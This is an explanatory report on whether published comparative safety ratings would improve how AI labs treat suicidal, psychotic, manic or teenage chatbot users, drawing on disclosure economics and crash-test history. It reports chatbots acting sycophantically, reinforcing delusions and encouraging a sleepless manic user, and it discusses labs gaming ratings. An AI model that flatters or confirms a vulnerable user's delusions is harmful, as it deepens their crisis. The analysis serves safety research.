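# Could Standardized Comparative Safety Ratings Change How AI Labs Handle Vulnerable Users?

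## What comparative safety ratings are and which chatbot users are at risk

A comparative safety rating is a published score or grade that lets people compare competing products on the same safety test. Crash-test results for new cars are the best-known example. Some organisations now try to rate AI chatbots in a similar way, including on how the chatbots respond to people who are suicidal or have lost touch with reality. The question is whether such ratings would lead AI labs, the companies that build chatbots, to protect those people better.

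More than a billion people use chatbots, and some of them write in the middle of a crisis. In May 2026 Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, launched a Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly modeled on crash testing. The institute is meant to test the AI products that children use most, show parents the results, and hold companies to a high standard. The nonprofit had already published assessments of the risks that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI pose to teenagers.

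### Ratings, standards, benchmarks, audits and certificates

In the United States, a new family car must meet a *minimum standard* set by federal law, a requirement that it passes or fails, with no credit for exceeding it. The carmaker's label declaring that the car complies is a *certificate*, a formal statement that a product met a stated requirement. (In Europe, a public authority issues the equivalent.) In an *audit*, an examiner with inside access, for instance to the factory's records, checks whether the company does what it claims. The crash test, with its fixed speed, barrier and dummy, corresponds to what AI researchers call a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test cases and scoring rules for AI models. A carmaker can run the crash test on a prototype and keep the result private. Buyers get a comparative rating only when someone runs the test on competing cars and publishes the results,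 as the US government has done since 1979 under its New Car Assessment Programme (NCAP).

Unlike a minimum standard, a rating rewards safety beyond the required level. A car that barely meets the law gets the same certificate as one that far exceeds it, but their NCAP ratings can differ by several stars.

The same distinctions apply to ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI introduced in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. An example of a minimum standard for such a product is the California law described in ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. The law requires chatbots that interact with minors to flag suicidal thoughts and redirect the user to emergency services. A certificate would be a signed statement that the product met that requirement. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a benchmark, a set of under-18 evaluations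 built from difficult cases involving self-harm, eating disorders and violence. OpenAI publishes its own models' results, but these don't let a parent compare ChatGPT with other companies' chatbots.

In 2026 Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, signed legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that gave it privileged access to study how their consumer apps differ from the versions researchers usually test. This is the nearest thing to an audit, but it concerns ChatGPT in general rather than ChatGPT for Teens. Common Sense Media rated the teen version an "unacceptable risk" in October 2026 after finding failures in five areas, as Bonifacic reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026). Such a rating is comparative to the extent that rival products are given the same test.

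Transluce's evaluation is also a rating, because Transluce tested 77 variants of AI models on the same simulated users (language models instructed to play a person in crisis) and published the results side by side.

### Who is at risk, and what a good reply looks like

A *vulnerable user* here is a person whose state or age raises the risk of harm from a chatbot's reply, above all someone who is suicidal, psychotic, manic or under 18. The definition doesn't require a diagnosis, because a lab that looked only for users with a known psychiatric history would probably miss many people. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of mental health harm linked to chatbots, and only 32.4% of them mentioned earlier mental illness, while 5.9% mentioned earlier psychosis. The respondents selected themselves, so these shares may not hold for everyone who comes to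 harm.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) defines a mental health crisis as a moment when distress overwhelms a person's ability to cope. In a *suicidal crisis*, the distress comes with thoughts of ending one's life and perhaps a plan. Anthropic said in December 2025 that it aimed for replies that show compassion and point the person towards a helpline, a mental health professional, or a trusted friend or relative, which is fairly typical of expert advice. Pointing someone to human help is called a *crisis referral*. The worst replies endorse suicide or give practical help with it.

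Chatbots can respond poorly to users at risk even when they avoid the worst replies. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues scored replies from five language models on a scale from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using a protocol designed with help from psychologists and people with lived experience. All five models handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly and relied on formulaic replies that often did not fit the user's situation. A stock paragraph with a hotline number is a crisis referral, but it may be a poor one. Refusing to talk about suicide at all is also a failure, because it turns away researchers, novelists and worried friends as well as people in danger.

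A *delusion* is a false belief that a person holds with conviction, whatever the evidence against it. *Psychosis* is a wider state in which a person's thinking, beliefs and perception lose contact with reality. Its main signs include delusions and hearing voices. OpenAI has published a sample exchange in which a user tells the model that passing aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The model's reply acknowledges the fear, states plainly that no aircraft can take or insert thoughts, offers a few steps for calming panic, and suggests contacting a doctor, a friend or a crisis line. A bad reply would confirm the belief, add detail to it or help the user act on it, which is called *delusion reinforcement*.

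*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes "delusional spirals", in which the user's behaviour and the chatbot's reinforce each other over many messages. It scores 16 chatbot behaviours, including endorsing the delusion outright, attributing grand significance to the user's ideas and expressing romantic affinity. Several are forms of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Sycophancy is a nuisance for most users, but for someone who has begun to believe in a secret mission, it removes one of the few things that might have made them doubt it.

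*Mania* is a state of abnormally high energy and mood, typically with little sleep and grandiose ideas. It can be harder to spot because a manic person may sound delighted. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a user who feels invincible after two nights without sleep and says they can drive around the clock. The company conceded that ChatGPT might take this as play and encourage it with curious questions. A good reply would explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous and recommend rest before anything else.

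Clinicians do not always agree on which replies are desirable. When OpenAI had clinicians judge replies in such conversations, they reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. Chance agreement on a two-way choice would be about 50%. Transluce defined its 14 behaviours with more than 30 clinical experts, but describes only half of the behaviours as having a well-understood effect on people in crisis and the rest as exploratory. One unclear case is helping with a short story about suicide when details suggest the story is about the user. Any rating has to turn judgements like these into points, so two careful raters could rank the same products differently.

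### How many users show such signs

The usual starting point is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published in October of that year. It estimated that in a given week:

- 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent;
- 0.07% showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania;
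- 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

The Australian Psychological Society put the first two groups at 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. The groups overlap, so adding the figures would count some people more than once.

In a newer count, the share of conversations involving mental health varied widely with the definition used. In August 2026, McBain and colleagues published an analysis of 620,699 publicly available ChatGPT conversations, which epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026) summarised. In about 1,300 of them (0.21%), an identifiable person sought help for a psychological problem, while about 30,000 (4.90%) were classified as having any mental health content. Neither figure is an estimate of crises, and people had chosen to make these conversations public. The higher figure is also uncertain because the classifier wrongly flagged about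 one in twenty irrelevant conversations in a check against human coders (a specificity of 95%). If that error rate held across the whole collection, false positives alone could account for nearly all of the 4.90%.

OpenAI's estimates face the same difficulty, as the company says. Suppose that 70 users in every 100,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches all of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else. It will flag about 170 people, and about 100 of them will be false alarms. A detector can also miss people who only hint at their distress or hide it.

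A Pew Research Center survey (2026) found that 64% of US teenagers use chatbots and 12% have used them for emotional support or advice. In a survey cited by *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health. Most of these people are presumably not in danger, but a crisis could well begin in one of these conversations.

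The counts are good evidence that the group is large in absolute terms, even if OpenAI's percentages are off by a factor of several, but they are poor evidence of almost anything else. They are based on what people typed, which is weak evidence of a diagnosis and weaker evidence of an injury or death. They also have no comparison group of similar people who do not use chatbots, so they cannot show whether chatbots cause crises, relieve them or are simply used by people already in crisis. There is also little baseline data. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, when disturbing conversations spread in 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

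### What a lab can adjust

The deepest change is to the model itself, through training. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for appropriate answers so that it gives them more often. Training involves trade-offs. In one 2025 test, Anthropic had its models continue real conversations in which an earlier model might already have been flattering the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic explained that it had trained Haiku to push back more, which could feel excessive to users, and had toned this down in Opus.

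A *system prompt* is the set of instructions a model receives before every conversation, and a lab can rewrite it without retraining the model. A *classifier* is a small separate model that checks the conversation for signs of risk. On Claude's app, a positive result brings up a *crisis banner* with a helpline for the user's country. OpenAI also uses classifiers to block replies, and has admitted that some harmful content got through because the classifier underestimated its severity. Lowering the threshold for blocking catches more of this content but also causes more false alarms.

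*Routing* passes a sensitive conversation to a different model that handles it more safely. Other tools address risk that builds up over time, since OpenAI found that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time.

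*Age settings* determine which product a user gets. Anthropic requires users of Claude's app to be 18 or over and disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. OpenAI estimates users' ages and moves those who appear to be under 18 into ChatGPT for Teens. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive *parental alerts* about possible self-harm. In August 2026, Common Sense Media pointed out that outsiders did not know how long these alerts took or how often the system failed to send them. Two months later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the alerts had failed.

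Several of these measures operate outside the model, which complicates testing. Most researchers access a model through its API, the interface meant for software developers, while the public uses a consumer product with added prompts, filters and banners. A test through the API mostly measures training, so a better banner or a faster parental alert would not improve a lab's rating. Transluce found that, banners aside, models were not generally safer in the consumer apps than through the API.

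### Three questions for the evidence

*Does a rating change what a company does?* Economic theory suggests when it should, and natural experiments and trials in other industries have compared firms that faced public ratings with firms that did not. Studies of buyers also matter, because a company gains less from a good rating that its customers ignore. For chatbots, the direct evidence is a few recent product ratings and case histories of what has made labs act before.

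A change made in response to ratings may reduce harm or only raise the score. The evidence is clearest for cars, because authorities record road deaths regardless of how a car did in laboratory tests. Hospital ratings can similarly be checked against patients' outcomes. Chatbot tests with simulated users measure the quality of replies, which is only a proxy for whether real users come to less harm.

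*Does the result carry over to chatbots?* No experiment can settle this directly, so answering it means comparing conditions in the chatbot market with those where ratings have worked. Some of the differences are large. A lab can change its chatbot the day after a test, whereas a car leaves the factory in a fixed form. Repeating the same crash also gives nearly the same result each time, but a chatbot can respond safely to a message once and harmfully to the same message the next time.

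## Why publishing a score might change what a company does

A company with an unusually safe chatbot has a reason to prove it to the public without waiting for an outside rater. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under ideal conditions, almost every company in a market would end up disclosing its quality. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews this argument, which economists call *unraveling*, and the reasons it often fails.

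Suppose four chatbots would score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a safety test, and buyers know these four scores but not which chatbot has which. If no company publishes its score, buyers assume each chatbot is average, at 60. The company with the best chatbot therefore gains by publishing its 90. Buyers then know that the other three average 50, so the company with a 70 publishes too. The remaining two average 40, so the company with a 50 also publishes. Only the company with the lowest score doesn't publish, and buyers can infer that its chatbot would score 30.

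If markets worked like this, outside ratings would add nothing. But plenty of companies keep quiet. Many makers of higher-fat salad dressing withheld the fat content until US law made them print it, and sales of the fattiest dressings then fell significantly. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind unraveling:

- quality varies along a single, well-defined dimension;
- sellers know the quality of their own products fully, and buyers don't;
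- disclosure costs nothing;
- sellers do not act strategically towards one another;
- buyers will pay something for any improvement in quality;
- buyers all have the same preferences;
- buyers draw the right conclusion from silence;
- everyone knows how quality is spread across the market.

The assumption that people will be suspicious of silence looks especially weak. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, some players held private information and others had to guess it. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the others were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

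A company may also keep quiet because any figure would hurt the whole industry. Cigarette makers have been reluctant to publish the long-term harm of smoking, even when their own brand was less harmful than others. A lab that announced the industry's lowest rate of encouraging suicidal users would be in a similar position. It has easier options. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* that AI suppliers can advertise favourable benchmarks and under-report safety risks. Forcing companies to publish whatever they find doesn't entirely solve this, because they may then look less hard. A drug company, for instance, might run fewer studies of side effects.

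### What an outside rater adds

An outside rater, rather than the company, decides whether to disclose the results. It also gives every product the same test, so a lab cannot pick the test on which it does best. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for third-party assessment of AI partly because the assessors are independent, meaning they have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. The lab's consent still matters, because assessors need access to the model and permission to probe it for risks. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such work.

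A rater's independence also depends on who funds it. Companies that issue bonds choose the agency that rates them and pay its fee, which gives the agency a motive to be generous. *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?* (Liu, Ranjan and Shiller, 2020) describes a different arrangement for cars, in which insurers have historically funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit that runs its own crash ratings. Insurers presumably pay out less when cars protect people. It is not obvious who the equivalent funder would be for chatbots.

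### How a score could reach the people who decide

The most familiar way for a score to change what a company does is through its customers. Buyers respond to a bad score by switching to a rival, and the company improves its product to win them back. According to Dranove and Jin, conventional wisdom holds that strong reviews in *Consumer Reports*, a US product-testing magazine, helped Japanese carmakers break into the American market in the 1970s. For this to work, people have to see the score, understand it and learn something from it that they did not already believe. They also have to care about safety and be able to switch.

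Liu and colleagues explain that a carmaker deciding whether to spend more on safety considers the buyers who are close to choosing another car. The preferences of loyal customers may not affect its revenue, and neither do the interests of hospitals or a victim's relatives. OpenAI estimates that well under 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users are in crisis, so a lab could lose all such users with little effect on sales. A safety score's effect on sales therefore depends mostly on people who are not in crisis themselves, such as parents choosing a chatbot for a teenager.

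Reputation among peers and staff can matter even if no customer reads the rating. If a lab recruits people by emphasizing its concern for safety, it would be awkward to explain to job applicants why it came last in a well-known ranking. But specialists have to respect the test, and the staff who feel embarrassed need enough authority to change the product. Staff who think the test is silly will probably argue with the rater instead.

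Institutional buyers, unlike individuals, can write a rating into a contract. Many US insurers refuse to pay for treatment at hospitals without a recognised credential, which threatens a hospital much more than losing a few well-informed patients. A school district could similarly demand a minimum score before it buys a chatbot. It would need a rating of the version on offer, which may have different filters from the public app, and would have to spend enough for the lab to care. Even then, someone who writes to a chatbot at three in the morning is probably using a personal account, so the district's contract helps them only if the lab makes the same fix for personal accounts too.

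Regulators and courts can attach consequences to a score. US law mandated the disclosure of cars' rollover risk in 2000, which helped bring about a minimum rollover standard in 2005. In a lawsuit, a published failure might help a plaintiff argue that the company knew of the danger, if the test resembled the conversation at issue. Attaching such consequences requires legal authority and a test that can withstand a challenge from the company's lawyers.

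Some evidence suggests that consequences matter more than publicity. In a study of 42 US states cited by Dranove and Jin, Hanushek and Raymond found that laws holding schools accountable for results raised maths and reading scores, while publishing report cards had no effect of its own. Schools are very different from AI labs, but the finding is a reason to doubt that a public ranking would be enough to change what labs do.

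Engineers may respond to a rating even when it carries no threat, simply because it shows them how their chatbot compares with others. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer, says that chatbots may do well on a single crisis message but struggle over several turns, which is how people really use them. An outside test could expose this weakness, and engineers could then treat it as a bug to fix. For that to happen, the test has to reveal a failure that the lab's own tests missed, in enough detail for the engineers to reproduce it. Full transcripts provide that detail and a letter grade does not, but transcripts also show the lab exactly what to train for.

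### When the test covers only part of the job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested. The two economists built a model that shows when the opponents are right.

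In the model, a *principal* (the school) pays an *agent* (the teacher), who divides effort between tasks. Effort t₁ goes to basic skills and t₂ to higher-order thinking, at a personal cost C to the teacher. The school gets a benefit B from both, but it sees only a noisy score for basic skills, x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error. It pays a fixed wage plus an amount α for each point of the score. The teacher then puts effort into basic skills until the cost of a little more equals α. If the best outcome involves some effort on both tasks, the best α for the school and teacher together is:

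α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly further effort on each task gets harder. σ² is the noise in the score, and r is how much the teacher dislikes risk. The important term is C₁₂, which measures how much work on one task makes further work on the other harder.

When C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete for the teacher's time, and a bigger reward for basic skills draws effort away from thinking skills. The formula subtracts that loss from the benefit, so if the loss is large enough, the best reward is zero or negative. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a home renovation that is worthless unless the builder works carefully. The owner cannot measure that care. If the builder can shift effort freely between care and speed, the owner does best to pay a flat fee, with no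 bonus for finishing on time.

When C₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, so a stronger reward makes sense. Either case could arise with chatbots. Training a model to recognise distress in general should help in conversations that no rater tests. Training it to give a hotline number in response to certain phrases probably won't, and it takes engineers' time away from other work.

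The flat fee works in the model only because people may do some good work without a bonus. A badly designed rating could therefore do the most harm at a lab that already takes care with conversations the rating doesn't test, because a lab that takes no such care has no effort to divert. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first. A lab could imitate this by giving a separate team a fixed budget for dangers the ratings miss, but a rater cannot require it to.

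Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt the model to AI benchmarks. Their benchmark designer chooses how much weight each test item gets, and a lab then decides where to invest. For a single item, the best weight is v = xw/(x + rs), where w is the social value of better performance, x is how readily effort improves it, s is the noise in the result and r is again dislike of risk. If w and x are both 1, the best weight is 1 when there is no noise, but only half that when rs is also 1. The lab has less reason to pay for better training if it can't be confident that the score will reflect the improvement. Chatbots' replies to the same message vary, so a rater would need to run each test conversation many times to reduce the noise.

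Rating labs on a measure also changes what the measure indicates. According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Suppose that, before anyone rates chatbots, the labs that take the most care over suicidal users also tend to give hotline numbers. Counting hotline numbers is then a decent way to identify careful labs. Once the count determines a public ranking, every lab can add the number, and the count no longer distinguishes careful labs from careless ones.

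Some ways of raising a score are more honest than others. *Test-specific optimisation* is real improvement, but only in the conditions the test covers. A lab can drift into it with good intentions by fixing each failure the rater reports. *Gaming* raises the score through deception, selection or misreporting, without the improvement the score is meant to show.

### A worked example

How much damage this does depends on how much effort the lab makes overall. Suppose that a chatbot would have 100 harmful conversations if its lab did nothing. Of these, 40 involve explicit statements of suicidal intent, which a rating tests for, and 60 involve delusions that build up slowly, which it misses. A unit of effort prevents either 4 conversations of the tested kind or 6 of the untested kind.

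| Situation | Effort on tested kind | Effort on untested kind | Tested kind left | Untested kind left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrated | 2 | 2 | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| Rated, same effort | 4 | 0 | 24 | 60 | 84 |
| Rated, a quarter more effort | 5 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Rated, double the effort | 8 | 0 | 8 | 60 | 68 |
| Double the effort, split evenly | 4 | 4 | 24 | 36 | 60 |

If the rated lab works no harder than before, harmful conversations of the tested kind fall from 32 to 24, and the rater would naturally report a success, but the total rises from 80 to 84. The lab has to raise its effort by a quarter just to get back to 80. If it doubles its effort, 68 harmful conversations remain, which is clearly better than the 80 without a rating but worse than the 60 it could have reached by splitting the same effort evenly. After 10 units of effort, the lab has removed all the harm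 that the test can detect, and further effort on the test does not reduce the other 60 harmful conversations.

The rating does better if some of the training carries over. If each unit of effort spent on the tested kind also removed 2 harmful conversations of the untested kind, the rated and unrated labs would both end up at 76 with 4 units of effort. Any extra effort by the rated lab would then leave it with fewer harmful conversations than the unrated one. The choice of test also matters. Testing only the other kind, where each unit removes 6, would bring the total down from 80 to 76 with no extra effort and no carry-over. Tests for explicit suicidal statements may well be easier to write than tests for delusions that build slowly, but that is a poor reason to leave the delusions out.

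### What to announce and what to keep secret

A rater could also hide which kind of conversation it will test. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) analyses the same choice for school exams by comparing them to police on a road. Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road and fine drivers $200 for each watched mile on which they speed. If nobody knows where the police are, speeding costs an average of $20 a mile. A driver who gains $5 a mile from speeding will slow down everywhere, but one who gains $30 will speed everywhere. If the police announce their position, the $30 driver slows down for those 10 miles, but the $5 driver starts speeding on the other 90.

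So secrecy works better on people who can comply easily, while announcement works better on those who find it hard. Lazear recommends announcing the exact requirements of the test to pupils who find learning hard, since they might otherwise give up altogether.

In the worked example, a lab that could not tell the tested kind from the untested kind might split its effort evenly, and each unit of effort would then remove 5 harmful conversations on average. An announced test that prompts 8 units of effort leaves 68 harmful conversations, so a secret test would leave fewer only if it prompted more than 6.4 units. A large lab with a safety team and a reputation to protect might well do that much. A small company that would otherwise do nothing may achieve more with a published checklist.

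Raters can publish the criteria for a good reply well in advance while keeping the test conversations secret and writing new ones for each round. Releasing the old conversations after each round would give engineers the detail they need without revealing the next test.

How finely the rater reports the results also matters. With a simple pass mark, a company just below the line has a strong reason to improve a little, as Liu and colleagues explain, but a company above it gets no credit for going further. A company far below may not try. Adding more grades gives the better companies something to aim for but weakens the incentive to cross each line. A continuous score avoids the problem of badly placed lines.

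### Which assumptions fail for chatbots

Disclosure theory assumes that buyers want more of the quality being rated. But a person convinced they have a secret mission may prefer a chatbot that agrees, and a bad score for reinforcing delusions could even attract them. If at-risk users choose this way, a lab that improves its replies loses them to a less careful rival. The pressure to improve would then have to come from others, including parents, institutional buyers and regulators.

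Many chatbots are also free, so a lab cannot charge those users more for a safer product and loses little immediate revenue when one leaves. Public schools are a partial parallel. Dranove and Jin note that most pupils pay no tuition, that their choice of school often depends on where they live, and that good schools fill up. Chatbot users aren't limited by location or capacity in this way, and someone who pays nothing can try a rival in minutes. Free access therefore makes switching easier, but each switch matters less to the lab, at least until it earns money from free users through advertising or subscriptions.

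Quality also has more than one dimension. *AI and Suicide Prevention* reports that there is no clear agreement on metrics or benchmarks for suicide and self-harm. One chatbot might be the best at crisis referral and the worst at resisting delusions over a long conversation. When several raters weigh these abilities differently, a lab can quote whichever rater ranks it first.

The assumption that sellers fully know the quality of their own products is also wrong for AI labs, but this strengthens the case for ratings. Carmakers can crash a prototype before they sell the car, but labs cannot test every long conversation that a distressed person might have with a chatbot. An outside test therefore has a fair chance of finding something the lab didn't know.

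Finally, a lab may change its model every week. A score describes the version that the rater tested, which may be gone by the time a parent reads about it. A lab with a good score might hesitate to advertise it, because the next version could do worse and people would expect to see that result too. Rapid change does let engineers respond to a bad result within days. But the lab gets public credit for the fix only if the rater retests soon afterwards, and scores from yearly tests will be out of date most of the time.

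## Whether published crash tests made cars safer

Crash ratings began in the United States in 1979, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, started driving new cars into a rigid barrier at 35 mph and publishing the results. It wanted to help buyers and to get carmakers to improve their cars without new regulations. The legal standard at the time used a 30 mph crash. Energy rises with the square of speed, so a 35 mph crash has 36% more energy. Most of the first 13 cars buckled badly around the occupants, and more than half of the dummy readings were above the legal injury limits.

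In the US NCAP, belted dummies record the impact on the head and chest. NHTSA converts these readings into a probability of serious injury, which it then converts into a star rating. It chose stars after testing several formats with focus groups in 1993, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. NHTSA added a side crash test for model year 1997 and a rollover rating for 2001.

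The insurers' institute, IIHS, began testing in 1995 with a different crash, in which cars travelling at 40 mph hit the barrier with only 40% of their width. A full-width crash spreads the force across the whole front of the car, so it mostly tests the belts and airbags. An offset crash concentrates the force on one side and shows whether the cabin keeps its shape. IIHS therefore uses both the dummy readings and how far the structure intrudes into the cabin to grade each car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. NHTSA left intrusion out of its star ratings, and one of its officials told GAO that such observations were subjective and hard to repeat.

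Euro NCAP published its first results in 1997. Several governments sponsored it, along with motor clubs and consumer groups. It also used an offset frontal crash, and its inspectors could deduct points when a real person would probably fare worse than the dummy had. Carmakers were very hostile at first. According to the European Commission, they claimed that the criteria were so severe that no car could earn four stars for protecting its occupants. Cars began earning four stars in July 1997, and the Renault Laguna earned the first five in June 2001. Sceptics then suggested that a very small car could not be expected to earn five stars, until the Renault Modus did in November 2004.

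### How carmakers responded

By 2012 nearly every new car earned a good grade in the original IIHS offset test. People were still dying in frontal crashes in those cars, so IIHS investigated how. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers were small overlap crashes, in which only the front corner of the car hits something. These crashes often miss the main frame rails, which are designed to absorb the energy.

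IIHS introduced a test for this in 2012, with 25% of the car's width hitting the barrier. The differences between cars reappeared at once. Only about 10% of the cars tested earned a good grade and 40% were poor, as IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) recounts. By 2023 virtually every car it tested was good. (IIHS had to add a passenger-side version in 2017, for reasons that belong with how carmakers designed for the test.)

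This is probably the best evidence that ratings change designs. No federal standard required a car to do well in a small overlap crash. If cars had simply been getting safer in general, it would be odd that nearly all of them passed at 40% overlap and so few at 25%, and that results at 25% caught up only after someone started publishing grades for that test.

Rear seats are another example. Euro NCAP began rating the protection of rear passengers in frontal crashes in 2015. By 2020 almost all European vehicles had rear belts that tighten at the start of a crash and then give a little to spare the chest, according to Edwards's paper on rear-seat safety. American tests did not rate rear-passenger protection until recently. IIHS has since changed its 40% overlap test to emphasise it, and the earlier pattern has returned. Of the six vehicles whose grades IIHS (2026) published in October 2026,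 all were good in the small overlap test, but in the revised 40% test two were good, two were poor and two were in between.

How quickly a carmaker can respond depends on the part. Nissan redesigned its Kicks for model year 2025, and the car earned a poor grade in the revised test. Nissan changed the rear belts in June 2026, and the grade rose from poor to good. Kia replaced the marginal-rated headlights on its redesigned Telluride during the first model year, according to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026). A weak cabin is much harder to fix and usually has to wait for the next redesign, which may be years away. That may be why the industry needed up to a decade to master the small overlap test.

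Carmakers did not respond to every test, though. Euro NCAP also rated how well a car protects pedestrians it hits. About a decade into the scheme, when five stars for occupants had become normal, only one car had earned four stars for pedestrians and fewer than 7% had earned three. The European Commission called the industry's response "very poor" and expected it to improve only when legislation came into force. The carmakers, the rater and the publicity were the same in both cases, but an obvious difference is that the pedestrian isn't the one buying the car.

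### Whether better grades mean fewer deaths

Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, used American crashes from 2012 to 2020 to check whether carmakers had learned to pass the small overlap test without making anyone safer. They compared driver deaths per police-reported frontal crash, adjusting for driver age and sex, vehicle type and weight, and the number of vehicles involved. Drivers of cars rated good were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for cars rated marginal, though the 5% reduction was not statistically significant.

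The 12% figure almost certainly understates how much a better design helps in small overlap crashes, because federal data do not identify those crashes and the study had to include all frontal ones. If a quarter of the deaths in cars rated poor happen in small overlap crashes, and a better design helps in no others, deaths in those crashes would have to fall by about half to produce a 12% fall overall. However, going from an acceptable rating to a good one seems to add very little protection.

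Studies of older IIHS tests found larger effects. In 2005 Farmer compared drivers in head-on collisions between two vehicles of the same type, one graded good in the original offset test and one graded poor. The odds of death were 74% lower for the driver of the vehicle graded good. Because both drivers were in the same crash, the comparison controls for road and weather. But such collisions are rare, and the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 28% to 91%. When Farmer included other kinds of crash, the estimate fell to 34% and its interval included zero. For side crashes, Teoh and Lund reported in 2011 that drivers of vehicles rated good had a 70% lower risk of death than drivers of those rated poor, after adjusting for factors such as age and vehicle weight.

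The European figures support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. In collisions between two cars, those with three or four Euro NCAP stars were about 30% safer than those with two stars or no rating. The second group includes both cars that did badly and cars that were never tested. Many of the untested cars were presumably older designs, so some of the 30% may reflect the age of the car. The Commission also cites a 50% fall in the risk of serious injury in new models over a decade. That trend can't be attributed to Euro NCAP alone, since the Commission also credits legislation for the changes in car design.

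Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, tried to estimate the total effect of the IIHS tests. They compared the actual number of deaths each year with the number they would expect if the share of cars graded good had stayed where it was when each test began. If E is the reduction in the death rate in good cars, G₀ the initial share of good cars and G the share in a later year, then:

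lives saved = deaths × E × (G − G₀) / (1 − E × G)

For example, suppose that 1,000 people die in a year, good cars cut the death rate by 40%, and their share has risen from 10% to 90%. The formula gives 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 0.64, or 500 lives saved. Applying it to each test from 1999 to 2024 gave a total of 48,352 lives saved.

| IIHS test | Lower death rate in good cars, belted | Lower death rate in good cars, unbelted | Estimated lives saved |
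|---|---|---|---|
| Original 40% overlap front | 19% | 44% | 24,920 |
| Small overlap, driver side | 20% | 25% | 3,592 |
| Small overlap, passenger side | 3% | 16% | 185 |
| Side | 47% | 58% | 18,224 |
| Roof strength | 19% | 36% | 1,432 |

IIHS was assessing its own programme, but there are also other reasons to treat the total with caution. The calculation counts deaths per registered vehicle and does not adjust for age, sex or vehicle weight, so careful drivers who never crash make a good car look better. Separating belted from unbelted occupants lowered the estimate from 52,937 to 48,352, which shows how much one characteristic of the occupants can matter. Good cars also appear to help unbelted people most, which is a little suspicious because the crash-test dummies wear belts. A stronger cabin may do more for unbelted people, but the gap could also come from other differences between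 the cars or their drivers.

The larger assumption is that the share of good cars would never have risen without IIHS. NHTSA's own analysts were more cautious. In 2024 Kahane and Simons estimated that half a century of safety improvements saved 40,348 lives in 2019, about half of them through seat belts. They credited some lives to the earliest years of NCAP, but after that they attributed none directly to either testing programme, because they had already counted the improvements happening at the same time.

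### What else could explain the improvement

*Legal standards* tightened over the same period. New federal rules on side impacts and on electronic stability control, which helps a skidding driver keep control, took full effect between 2012 and 2015. To account for this, Schumacher and colleagues counted, from the date of each rule, only vehicles that had side airbags and stability control. Before they separated people by belt use, this lowered the estimate from 54,887 to 52,937, so the presence of these features doesn't explain much of it. Improvements in the features could still explain it, and so could NCAP. A roof that just met the new federal minimum would earn only a marginal grade from IIHS, which suggests the rating pushed carmakers further than the law did.

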